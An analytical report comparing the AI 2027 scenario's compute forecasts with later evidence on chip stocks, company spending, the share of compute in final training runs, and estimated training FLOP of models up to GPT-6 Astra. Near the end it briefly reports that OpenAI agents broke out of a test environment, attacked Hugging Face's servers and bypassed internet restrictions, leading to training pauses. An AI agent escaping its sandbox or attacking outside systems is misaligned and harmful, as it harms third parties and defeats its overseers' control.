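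Reaching 10 GW may bring less computing than he expected, because he underestimated the electricity each chip needs. He allowed 1,000 W for an H100 and 1,700 W for a B200, including data center overhead. Epoch AI's figures are about 45% and 23% higher, even though they leave out cooling.

Anthropic has come close to Dean's figures for the leading company. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that it spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, a rate close to $40 billion a year. Even with no growth in the last quarter, the total for 2026 would be about $29 billion, just under Dean's lower figure.

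Anthropic normally reserves computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand exceeded its supply in the third quarter, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Because it reserves so far ahead, part of its 2027 spending is already known, with about $70 billion of commitments due in the 12 months after September 2026. Dean has the leading company spending $75 billion on computing in the first nine months of 2027, so Anthropic's signed contracts alone put it somewhat behind that path, and new orders would add to its spending.

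Anthropic's yearly revenue rate has also already passed the $50 billion that Dean expected the leading company to reach by the end of 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

### Capital spending by the large cloud companies

Dean puts the world's spending on AI data centers at $600 billion in 2026, a figure that covers servers, networking, buildings, cooling and power equipment. Tomales Bay Capital's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), an investment firm's memo, puts the 2026 capital spending of the four largest cloud companies at about $725 billion, up 77% on 2025. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the $725 billion includes the four companies' capital spending unrelated to AI and excludes Oracle, CoreWeave, SpaceXAI, China and everyone else.

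Dean expected Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta to spend 57% of their 2025 budgets on AI servers and to receive 76% of the world's new AI computing. With the same proportions, a combined budget of $725 billion implies $415 billion of AI servers for the four companies and about $545 billion worldwide. By this estimate, spending is only about 9% ahead of his server forecast of $500 billion (25M H100e at $20,000 each).

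Other accounts put AI spending much further ahead. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) attributes nearly $700 billion to AI alone, but notes that part of it pays for leases, power contracts and upkeep of existing systems. Epoch AI expected the world's capital spending on AI to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year during 2026, the figure Dean gives for 2027. Because spending is rising, the total for 2026 would be lower than the rate reached during the year, so $1 trillion is the upper end.

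Higher prices explain part of the lead. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip. That is about $31,000 per H100e if the gigawatt covers only the computing equipment and the chips are Blackwells, compared with $24,000 in Dean's forecast for 2026. At the higher price, $600 billion would buy 19M H100e instead of 25M.

The table gives each item's position against the forecast. Ranges marked "projected" come from extending current growth or from other forecasters' expectations.

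| Item | AI 2027 | Evidence | Range | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18M H100e | 20M sold | 12M–16M running | On pace |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40M H100e | 52M | 40M–60M, projected | On pace or ahead |
| Leading company's share, late 2025 | 9% | 8.7% of chips sold | 6%–11% | On pace |
| Leading company's average computing, April 2026 to March 2027 | 5.3M H100e | 4.8M | 4.4M–5.2M, projected | Slightly behind |
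| xAI's chips, end of 2025 | 1.5M H100e | 0.6M | 0.55M–0.70M | Behind |
| Leading company's compute spending, 2026 | $30–40 billion | $50 billion, planned | | Ahead |
| World spending on AI data centers, 2026 | $600 billion | | $650 billion to $1 trillion | Ahead |
| Leading company's power, December 2027 | 10 GW | "low double-digit", planned | | On pace if built |

### Whether supply can keep up through 2027

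Dean assumed that chips would gain 1.35x a year in performance per unit of area, and forecast that chip area would grow 1.65x a year. If he was right about performance, the 2.5x annual growth in computing power sold implies that chip area has grown about 1.85x a year. Packaging and memory, the bottlenecks he expected, have not held production below his forecast.

The supply of memory may still limit growth in computing. Memory made up 63% of the cost of AI chips' components in Epoch AI's estimate of May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, though newer chips also carry more memory. Demand for computing is outrunning supply. Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A shortage may increase the leading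 company's share of computing, since the developers with the most revenue can outbid the others, but it also raises their costs.

Dean's supplement compares AI's projected electricity demand with total American generating capacity, but it does not treat the delivery of power equipment as a bottleneck. Tomales Bay Capital puts the wait for transformers at more than 160 weeks. At that pace, a transformer for a site opening in December 2027 had to be ordered by the end of 2024. Developers can shorten the wait by taking over sites that already have connections. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic is spreading its buildout across five sites with several developers. But the number of such sites is limited, and the leading companies are all looking for them at once.

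The same article argues that money is unlikely to be the limit in the near term, citing a $50 billion program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than 1 GW of Google's chips for Anthropic to lease, and another $15.2 billion to construct buildings with room for 1.43 GW. Anthropic pays over time instead of up front. Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google made a similar but more limited promise for the buildings. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt Broadcom backs and asked for 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it does not.

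Investors evidently will lend against an AI company's future revenue, but it is unclear how far such lending can grow. The two loans total about $50 billion, a twentieth of the yearly spending that Epoch AI expected, and the guarantors' income depends on the same boom that the loans finance. The large cloud companies have paid for most of the buildout, but in June Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's commitments of $895 billion are nearly seven times its cash, and it can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing.

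The forecast could slip even if all of this goes to plan, because the contracts run past December 2027. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agreement for about 3.5 GW of Google chips starts in 2027. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone plan to support more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Even if the two companies split that evenly and it all arrives on time, each will reach 10 GW from this source a year after the leading company in Dean's forecast does. OpenAI would have to find most of its "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027 elsewhere.

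## How much of a company's computing goes into the final training run

Dean forecasts the size of training runs from the leading company's total computing and the share of it that goes into one model, which he puts at about 40% through 2026. The best public estimates suggest that a leading company puts only 5 to 10% of its computing into final training runs, the pretraining and post-training that directly produce a released model. At that share, Agent-2's final run would use 2.5×10^27 to 5×10^27 FLOP, compared with 2×10^28 in the forecast.

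### OpenAI's spending in 2024

Epoch AI calculated OpenAI's share by estimating what the company spent on final runs and dividing that by its reported spending on computing. The reported figures come from documents that investors received in September 2024 and that The Information and The New York Times described. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion that year on computing to train models and $1.8 billion on inference, which is running the models for customers. It also listed $1 billion of research computing "amortized" over multiple years, meaning that its accounts spread the cost of a purchase over those years and show one year's portion. Epoch AI assumed two years, so OpenAI would have bought $2 billion of research computing in 2024. Research compute, which covers everything the company spends on developing models, then comes to $5 billion out of a total of $6.8 billion.

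For the final runs, Epoch AI looked at the models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, because a company pays for a run some months before the release. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the cost. Epoch AI assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and the middle of its ranges for chips, days and price gives about $390 million:

63,000 H100s × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 per hour = $390 million

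For the smaller models, Epoch AI estimated FLOP and then converted it to dollars. It estimated that GPT-4o took between 1×10^25 and 5×10^25 FLOP, and that reasoning models such as o1 took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the model they were built on. All the final runs together cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of research compute.

That share is very uncertain. If the three inputs for GPT-4.5 vary independently, the run cost between about $170 million and $900 million (a 90% range), or 3% to 18% of research compute. The guess about the amortization period matters less. Using one year instead of two raises the share for all final runs to 12%, and using three years lowers it to 8%. The spending figures also include OpenAI's projections for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI added training and research spending together because nobody outside the company knows where it drew the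 line between them.

In its review of the year, Epoch AI summarized the finding by saying that most of OpenAI's 2024 computing went to experiments, which is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The $4.5 billion left after the final runs is two-thirds of all the company's computing, but besides experiments it includes generated training data, abandoned runs, and any run for a model that OpenAI released after March 2025.

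### The MiniMax and Z.ai filings

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI developers, sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research computing. Both also publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate the computing behind each one. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, combined the two kinds of evidence for Epoch AI. They converted each model's FLOP to dollars:

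cost = FLOP / (FLOP/s per chip × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assumed that the companies used Nvidia's H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower connections between chips, so they set pretraining utilization at 15 to 35%, below the usual range. At 25% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, each 10^24 FLOP costs about $2.2 million. To account for uncertainty in utilization and price, they drew both at random 50,000 times, applying each pair of values to all the models.

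The table converts the shares into shares of all computing by adding each company's spending on serving customers, taken from a separate Epoch AI breakdown. For MiniMax and Z.ai, that breakdown covers only the 2025 part of the period.

| Company and period | Research compute | Final runs | Share of research compute | Share of all computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% | 7% |
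| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% | 18% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% | 12% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one product, the video model Hailuo 02. MiniMax published too little about it for a close estimate, so Denain and Wu put its training cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a range of 6.4% to 23.5%. This is an underestimate, because they could not also remove Hailuo's experiments from the research total. Epoch AI's breakdown gives MiniMax $142 million of research compute for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu give for twelve months. If the nine-month figure is right, the twelve-month total is higher than they give, and the share is lower.

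Z.ai's disclosed total covers only the computing it rented, so any chips of its own would add to the total and lower the final run's share. Its spending was also growing so fast that about 85% of the year's research compute fell in the last six months, which makes the result sensitive to how long a company takes to release a model after paying for it. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% utilization in the body of the article but 1 to 10% in the appendix. With the lower range, the same reinforcement learning would cost about three times as much.

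Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs, because they can copy what already works and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of training on more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Z.ai does not clearly fit. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question. Their argument is still a reason to use OpenAI's share, not MiniMax's, for the leading company in AI 2027.

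### Why 40% and 10% can both be right

Dean's 40% is a share of all the company's computing, while Epoch AI's 9.6% is a share of research compute. The categories also differ, so the next table groups Dean's 2024 split to make it comparable with OpenAI's reported spending.

| OpenAI in 2024 | Dean's split | Reported spending | Share of $6.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40% | $3 billion | 44% |
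| Generated data, experiments, research automation | 25% | $2 billion | 29% |
| Serving customers and monitoring | 35% | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| *Final runs of released models* | *not given* | *$480 million* | *7%* |

Dean gives training 40% of computing, close to the 44% that OpenAI's reported spending suggests. But his formula for Agent-1 and Agent-2 treats the whole training share as if it produced one model, while only about a sixth of OpenAI's $3 billion in training spending went into final runs of released models. Dean describes most of the training share as "trying to scale to next-generation pre-training runs", which covers failed attempts and models that OpenAI never released.

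His formula needs a share of chips, and a share of spending is a good substitute only if every chip costs the company the same. Spending $6.8 billion on Dean's 250,000 H100s works out to about $3.10 per chip-hour, well above the $2.12 in the middle of Epoch AI's range. GPT-4.5 took about 7.7 million of OpenAI's 91 million chip-days, or 8%. All the final runs in 2024 took about 10% of chip time, compared with about 7% of spending.

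Denain and Wu add that research uses chips less efficiently than a final run does, because experiments fail, wait and need debugging. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of a company's FLOP than of its spending. This difference does not affect a calculation like Dean's, which starts from a number of chips and applies the final run's utilization.

### Agent-1 and Agent-2 with a smaller share

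The table keeps Dean's chip numbers (an average of 1.62M H100e for Agent-1 and 5.3M for Agent-2), training periods and 30% utilization, and changes only the share of computing that goes into the final training run.

| Share of the company's computing | Agent-1, July 2025 to February 2026 | Agent-2, April 2026 to March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 36%, as in the forecast | 4.1×10^27 | 1.8×10^28 |
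| 10% | 1.0×10^27 | 5.0×10^27 |
| 7% | 7.1×10^26 | 3.5×10^27 |
| 5% | 5.1×10^26 | 2.5×10^27 |

Agent-2's training compute falls to between 120 and 240 times GPT-4's. The totals would be somewhat lower for a single model, because the 2024 share covers every model OpenAI released, and GPT-4.5 accounts for about four-fifths of it.

Nesov's estimates for the same two years, 6.5×10^26 and 3×10^27 FLOP, fall inside these ranges. He did not use OpenAI's spending, so the agreement gives the ranges some support. Both ranges are below the long-run trend extended from Grok 4, though. To stay on that trend, a company would have to put more than 10% of its computing into the final training run or have more computing than Dean estimates.

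The smaller run also needs far fewer chips at once. Five to ten percent of 5.3M H100e is 270,000 to 530,000, and Abilene alone had 764,000 in September 2026. A company that used 10% of its computing for a final run of Agent-2's published size would need about 21M H100e in total for a whole year. Dean forecasts that the company will average 15M in the last quarter of 2027, so on his growth path the run would end in 2028 at the earliest.

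### Company accounts for 2025 and 2026

No company has since disclosed what its final runs cost. The accounts do show how much computing goes to research as a whole, which is an upper limit on how much goes to final runs.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference, with a higher research share in 2024. If final runs still took 9.6% of research compute, as in 2024, they took about 5% of the total. But OpenAI's audited accounts, which Zitron (2026) reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* and the Financial Times checked independently, suggest a larger research share. *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (Jacobs) reports that OpenAI's research and development costs, including salaries, rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, of which $10.59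 billion went to Microsoft. If that payment bought computing, research took about 65% of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing, before counting its other suppliers. Final runs at the 2024 ratio would then be a little over 6% of the total.

The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI plans to spend $665 billion on training and running its models through 2030, with nearly $440 billion, about two-thirds, going to training.

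Anthropic's filing gives better totals but no more detailed breakdown. Epoch AI had earlier estimated from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts the actual bill for computing and infrastructure at $7.33 billion, 8% more than Epoch's total. For the first half of 2026, Tom's Hardware calculates that at least 66% of the spending went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, up from at least 52% a year earlier. Dean's split for 2026 assigns 70% to the same uses.

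Final runs would take about 6% of Anthropic's computing at OpenAI's 2024 ratio and about 15% at MiniMax's. Anthropic runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not say how it divides the part used for research. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* also gives computing costs only as a total, $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, from an amended filing.

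### What the forecasters could reply

Computing that a company uses outside the final training run still speeds up its progress. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms, which researchers find through experiments. Dean also shifts computing toward experiments, which use about 3×10^28 FLOP in 2027 in his quarterly budgets, slightly more than training does. Someone who cares mainly about how fast OpenBrain's research goes could accept a much smaller Agent-2 and keep most of the scenario.

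If OpenAI was already spending most of its computing on research outside final runs in 2024, it had made much of the shift toward research three years before the company in the scenario does. By Dean's figures, computing for experiments grows about 22-fold, from an average of 240,000 H100e in 2026 to 5.25 million in the last quarter of 2027. If a third of the company's computing went to experiments in 2026, reaching the same endpoint would take only a fourfold increase. Experiments would be further along at the start, but additional computing would contribute much less to the 2027 research speed-up.

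Counting post-training strengthens the forecasters' case on the size of the run. Epoch AI's share is for 2024, when reinforcement learning still used little computing. GPT-4.5 took about 6% of OpenAI's spending on computing, presumably mostly for pretraining. If pretraining keeps that share but is only 40% of a final run, as Dean expects for 2026, the whole run would take about 14%, or roughly 7×10^27 FLOP for Agent-2. That would put Agent-2 on the long-run trend, though still well under half of Dean's total.

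A company can also decide to use more of its computing to train one model. OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 while its total computing was growing fast, and Epoch AI argues that this leaves room for the size of runs to jump again. The chip counts don't rule out a run that uses 36% of OpenAI's computing for a year, but the company would have to take most of those chips away from the experiments it has so far preferred to run.

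## The largest training runs known or estimated since the forecast

The largest training run since AI 2027 appeared is probably the one behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The reported chips and training time imply between 6×10^26 and 1.3×10^27 FLOP in FP16. That is about as much compute as AI 2027 gives Agent-0, whose training ends in May 2025, and at most a third of what it gives Agent-1. OpenAI has not published a total for Astra, and the figures for other companies' models are also outside estimates, some of them little better than guesses.

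### GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4

GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, two months before AI 2027, and is the natural baseline for OpenAI's later runs. Epoch AI's estimated ranges for its chip count and training time imply 9×10^25 to 4×10^26 FLOP at 30% utilization, with a middle value of 2×10^26. A blog post, *the singularity* (2025), also puts the pretraining at about 2×10^26 FLOP over roughly 100 days, but it cites no source and so adds little support.

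xAI released Grok 3 in the same month. It was the first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP, and in 2025 Epoch AI extrapolated that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Outside analysts think that xAI pretrained Grok 3 on 100,000 H100s. Over 90 days at 40% utilization, that comes to 3×10^26 FLOP, which is inside the range for GPT-4.5, so the evidence does not show which of the two was larger.

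Grok 4 followed in July 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate of 5×10^26 FLOP made it the largest known model of that year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts Grok 4's training cost at around $500 million. A rough calculation gives a total of 4×10^26 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate. xAI indicated at the launch that it had pretrained Grok 4 with the same amount of compute as Grok 3, and three months of reinforcement learning on 100,000 H100s, at a third to a quarter of pretraining's utilization, would add about 9×10^25 FLOP.

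Some people have suggested that xAI reached 10^27 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calls the claim dubious, and xAI's chip count supports that judgment. If pretraining took 3×10^26, reinforcement learning would have had to supply the other 7×10^26. At the 20% utilization that Dean assumes for reinforcement learning, the 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus in March 2025 would have needed about 200 days, but Grok 4 came out only five months after Grok 3. Counted in FP8, though, the same chips could have passed 10^27 in that time, so part of the disagreement may be about number formats.

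In mid-2025, a reader checking AI 2027 against events quoted a training-compute figure for Grok 4 that was ten times too high, 4×10^27 to 6×10^27 FLOP, and took it as a sign that the forecast was on schedule.

### Why GPT-5 was smaller

OpenAI had used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered GPT model as for the one before it. Another such increase would have put GPT-5's pretraining at around 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer. Instead, GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI's article on the subject gives no figure for GPT-5. This comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute was growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5.

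Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Researchers then found the methods behind reasoning models, which made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Because post-training was only about 1% of the total, tripling it added about 2% to the compute needed, while tripling pretraining nearly tripled the total.

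Epoch AI estimates that new post-training methods let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training performs no better than one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new kind of post-training. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million. These are round numbers based on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

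The saving explains how a smaller GPT-5 could beat GPT-4.5 at tasks such as coding and search, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the same methods to GPT-4.5 and get something better still. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked time. The new methods needed high-quality training tasks, which took time to design, and a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on a large model because the model has to run through every practice task. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as it could before it had to release something. Lower running costs may also have been a reason, though OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one if cost had been the main worry.

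Chips were also in short supply. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. At 40% utilization, the run would take 145 days on 200,000 H100s or 90 days on about 320,000. Josh You thought it would be "pretty irresponsible" to tie up around half of the company's chips for three months, since OpenAI also had customers to serve and experiments to run.

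AI 2027 went wrong about 2025 in how long it expected chips to be used for Agent-0. Dean's figure for OpenAI's chips was close to You's, but he expected 240,000 H100e to be used for eight months, far longer than the three months You expected.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, or under about 6×10^25 FLOP. The models trained with the most compute were often not the best. Grok 4 was not clearly better than smaller rivals, and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". Nesov guesses that even GPT-5.1 used the same relatively small pretraining run as GPT-4o.

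### The prediction about GPT-6

Epoch AI did not expect training runs to stay small. Post-training could grow quickly only because it started from almost nothing. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could scale it up tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months, and any large increase after that would also greatly increase total training compute. Epoch AI thought growth at the current rate could not continue for much more than a year. It expected developers to then return to the older trend, with GPT-6 probably taking more training compute than GPT-4.5.

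Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, made a similar argument. He wrote that further scaling of pretraining would come once reasoning methods reached "log-linear returns", the point where each further gain requires multiplying the computing again. You was more cautious about dates, telling Transformer that he expected no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. To release a model 100 times larger every two years, a company would have to increase its computing tenfold every year, which he considered unrealistic. Releasing one every three years would require about fivefold growth a year.

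Epoch AI also listed reasons it might be wrong. Companies could run short of good pretraining data or training tasks. It could also become unclear how to count training compute, since a company might use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and it is debatable whether the large model's compute belongs in the smaller one's total.

### Mythos 5 and other models without official figures

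Nesov thinks Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's leading models of 2026, probably used the 1.3×10^27 FLOP he assigns to the year's largest pretraining runs. He derived that figure from the chips a leading company could have had. He adds that GPT-5.5 may be at the same level, or that its base model would get there with further training as GPT-5.6. There is no firmer estimate for Mythos 5, and nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI has confirmed any of this.

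The prices are consistent with the guess. A model's cost per input token rises with its number of active parameters. When a developer has enough data, training compute rises with the square of that number, because a larger model also needs proportionally more tokens. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Mythos 5, twice the price of Opus 4.6. If prices tracked costs exactly, Mythos 5 would have twice the active parameters of Opus 4.6 and four times the pretraining compute. But prices don't track costs exactly, and Nesov thinks the company's gross margin on these models may exceed 70%, which would leave it a lot of room to set prices for other reasons.

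Nesov's estimate of 1.3×10^27 for Mythos 5 is in FP8, and converting it to FP16 halves it to 6.5×10^26. The unconverted figure is above Agent-0's 10^27, but the converted one is about a third below it and less than a sixth of Agent-1's 4×10^27. Nesov's figure covers only pretraining, while Dean's totals also include post-training. By Dean's percentages, pretraining accounts for 5×10^26 to 6×10^26 of Agent-0's total, so if Nesov is right, Mythos 5 slightly exceeds Agent-0 in pretraining compute.

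Epoch AI's latest articles give no training-compute estimates for Anthropic's Fable models, Google's Gemini 4 or the Grok models of 2026. The ten newest items on its *Publications* page, the latest dated November 18, 2026, cover spending, chips, software security and tests of what the models can do. Epoch AI's database could still contain an estimate that never became an article.

### GPT-6 Astra

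Evidence about training compute is better for Astra than for any other 2026 model, because two executives talked about the hardware. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said Astra was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. He declined to discuss the architecture or other internal details when the interviewer asked about the model's size and whether OpenAI had pretrained it from scratch. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but contains no chip count or FLOP total.

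Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that OpenAI had trained the model on roughly 100,000 or more Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) at one point calls these server racks, which cannot be right. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs, or about 18 million H100e. Chip makers had sold only about 20 million H100e in total by the end of 2025.

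Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) adds that the run took place at Abilene and lasted 90 to 120 days. Those inputs are enough for a bottom-up estimate in FP16:

- 100,000 chips × 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s = 2.5×10^20 FLOP/s
- at 40% utilization, 1×10^20 FLOP/s
- over 90 days, 7.8×10^26 FLOP, and over 120 days, 1.0×10^27

The total falls to 5.8×10^26 FLOP at 30% utilization for 90 days and rises to 1.3×10^27 FLOP at 50% for 120 days. The chip count is plausible for Abilene, whose first two buildings had 255,000 H100e by December 2025. That is almost exactly 100,000 Blackwell chips, so OpenAI may have given Astra both buildings as soon as they were ready.

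The duration is less certain, since Infobae gives no source for it. Its cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion cannot serve as a check, because it is the same chips and days multiplied by $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. *GPT 6*, a commentator's page on the model, gives approximate dates that suggest a longer run, with training starting around January 2026 and pretraining ending around July. If Astra used 100,000 chips for all six months, the total would be about 1.6×10^27. It is also unclear how much post-training the reported run includes. Brockman said much of the compute went into safety and alignment but did not give a share.

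Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5 looks correct, although OpenAI has not confirmed it. This conclusion does not depend much on the reported training duration. A cluster of 100,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to 250,000 H100s, would match the middle estimate for GPT-4.5 in 31 days and the highest estimate in 66. If the chips did only reinforcement learning, at 20% utilization, they would still perform 3.9×10^26 FLOP in 90 days, about twice the middle estimate for GPT-4.5.

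Astra's run did not return OpenAI to the long-run trend of 5x a year estimated by Epoch AI. It used three to four times as much chip time as GPT-4.5's run 18 months earlier, which is growth of 2x to 2.5x a year. Extending the 5x trend from Grok 4 gives 3.2×10^27 FLOP for September 2026, about three to four times Astra's totals calculated at 40% utilization. Kumar and Manning's method came closer. The reconstruction from their inputs gave a largest run of 4×10^26 FLOP in 2025 and 1.5×10^27 by the end of 2026, compared with Epoch AI's 5×10^26 for Grok 4 and roughly 10^27 for Astra.

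The table gives every estimate in FP16, with two of AI 2027's models for comparison.

| Model | Date | FLOP, FP16 | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2×10^26 (9×10^25 to 4×10^26) | Epoch AI's ranges for chips and days | Both inputs uncertain |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3×10^26 | 100,000 H100s for 90 days | Duration assumed |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10^26 | Epoch AI | Size of the reinforcement learning |
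| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI | No total given |
| Mythos 5 | 2026 | 6.5×10^26, pretraining only | Nesov's guess | No evidence about the model itself |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 6×10^26 to 1.3×10^27 | Reported chips and days | Source of the duration unknown |
| *Agent-0* | *May 2025* | *1×10^27* | *Dean* | |
| *Agent-1* | *February 2026* | *4×10^27* | *Dean* | |

Astra and Agent-0 use nearly the same number of chips, 250,000 and 240,000 H100e. OpenAI appears to have started training Astra more than a year later than the scenario's company starts training Agent-0, and to have trained it for three or four months instead of eight.

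Huang expects the next training run to be larger. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online, four times the number that trained Astra, and Infobae notes that they could fill the entire Abilene site. A 90-day run on all 400,000 at 40% utilization would use 3.1×10^27 FLOP in FP16. Huang gave no start date or duration, and a cluster of that size could also run several jobs.

### A forecasting question about 10^27

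The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 1, 2027. It opened in September 2025 and takes separate forecasts for American and other developers. Its public page showed no probability in December 2025, so it provides rules for judging whether a model counts but no odds to compare with AI 2027's.

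Under those rules, the organizers use a developer's own statement about training compute. If there is none, they wait for an estimate from Epoch AI and ignore its confidence rating. They would therefore accept a "Speculative" estimate, which could be wrong by a factor of about 31, on the same terms as a developer's published total.

Astra came out inside the window, and its likely training compute is above or below the threshold depending on the run's length and utilization. The question does not specify a number format, and in FP8 the same chips and days give 1.2×10^27 to 2.6×10^27, all above the threshold. Estimates of 9×10^26 and 1.1×10^27 would describe practically the same run but lead to opposite answers. The question is therefore a better test of what Epoch AI will publish by next June than of whether a company has trained a model that large.

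### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning in August 2026, after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. *GPT 6* dates the pause from August 14 to August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company also kept its largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run on hold until August 28. Astra came out six days later, so the delayed run can have contributed little to it and was presumably meant for a later model.

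Two weeks is 12 to 16% of a run that lasts 90 to 120 days, so the model loses about that much training if the release date stays fixed. If the company keeps the run the same size instead, the model arrives two weeks later, and a 5x yearly trend would have raised the expected size by only about 6% in that time. The company could also have used the chips for pretraining or for customers during those two weeks.

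Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It is unclear whether the pause delayed any particular model.

OpenAI began a broader pause in late September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), it covered training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use" for the company's most capable models. Taken literally, that would not cover ordinary pretraining, because a model learning to predict text does not use tools. By November 17 Epoch AI had tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on real work tasks. OpenAI may have done most of that model's training before the pause.

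These delays are too short to explain the difference between AI 2027 and the known runs. Astra is more than a year behind Agent-0, and most of that gap opened in 2025, before any of the pauses.

### What secrecy hides

Outsiders can only estimate the training compute of models they know about. To list the models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked for published benchmark scores as high as those of models it already knew to be that large, and it also searched Chinese leaderboards. Models that a company keeps for its own use, abandoned training runs, and large models used only to generate training data for smaller ones may be missing from the list because they have no public scores.

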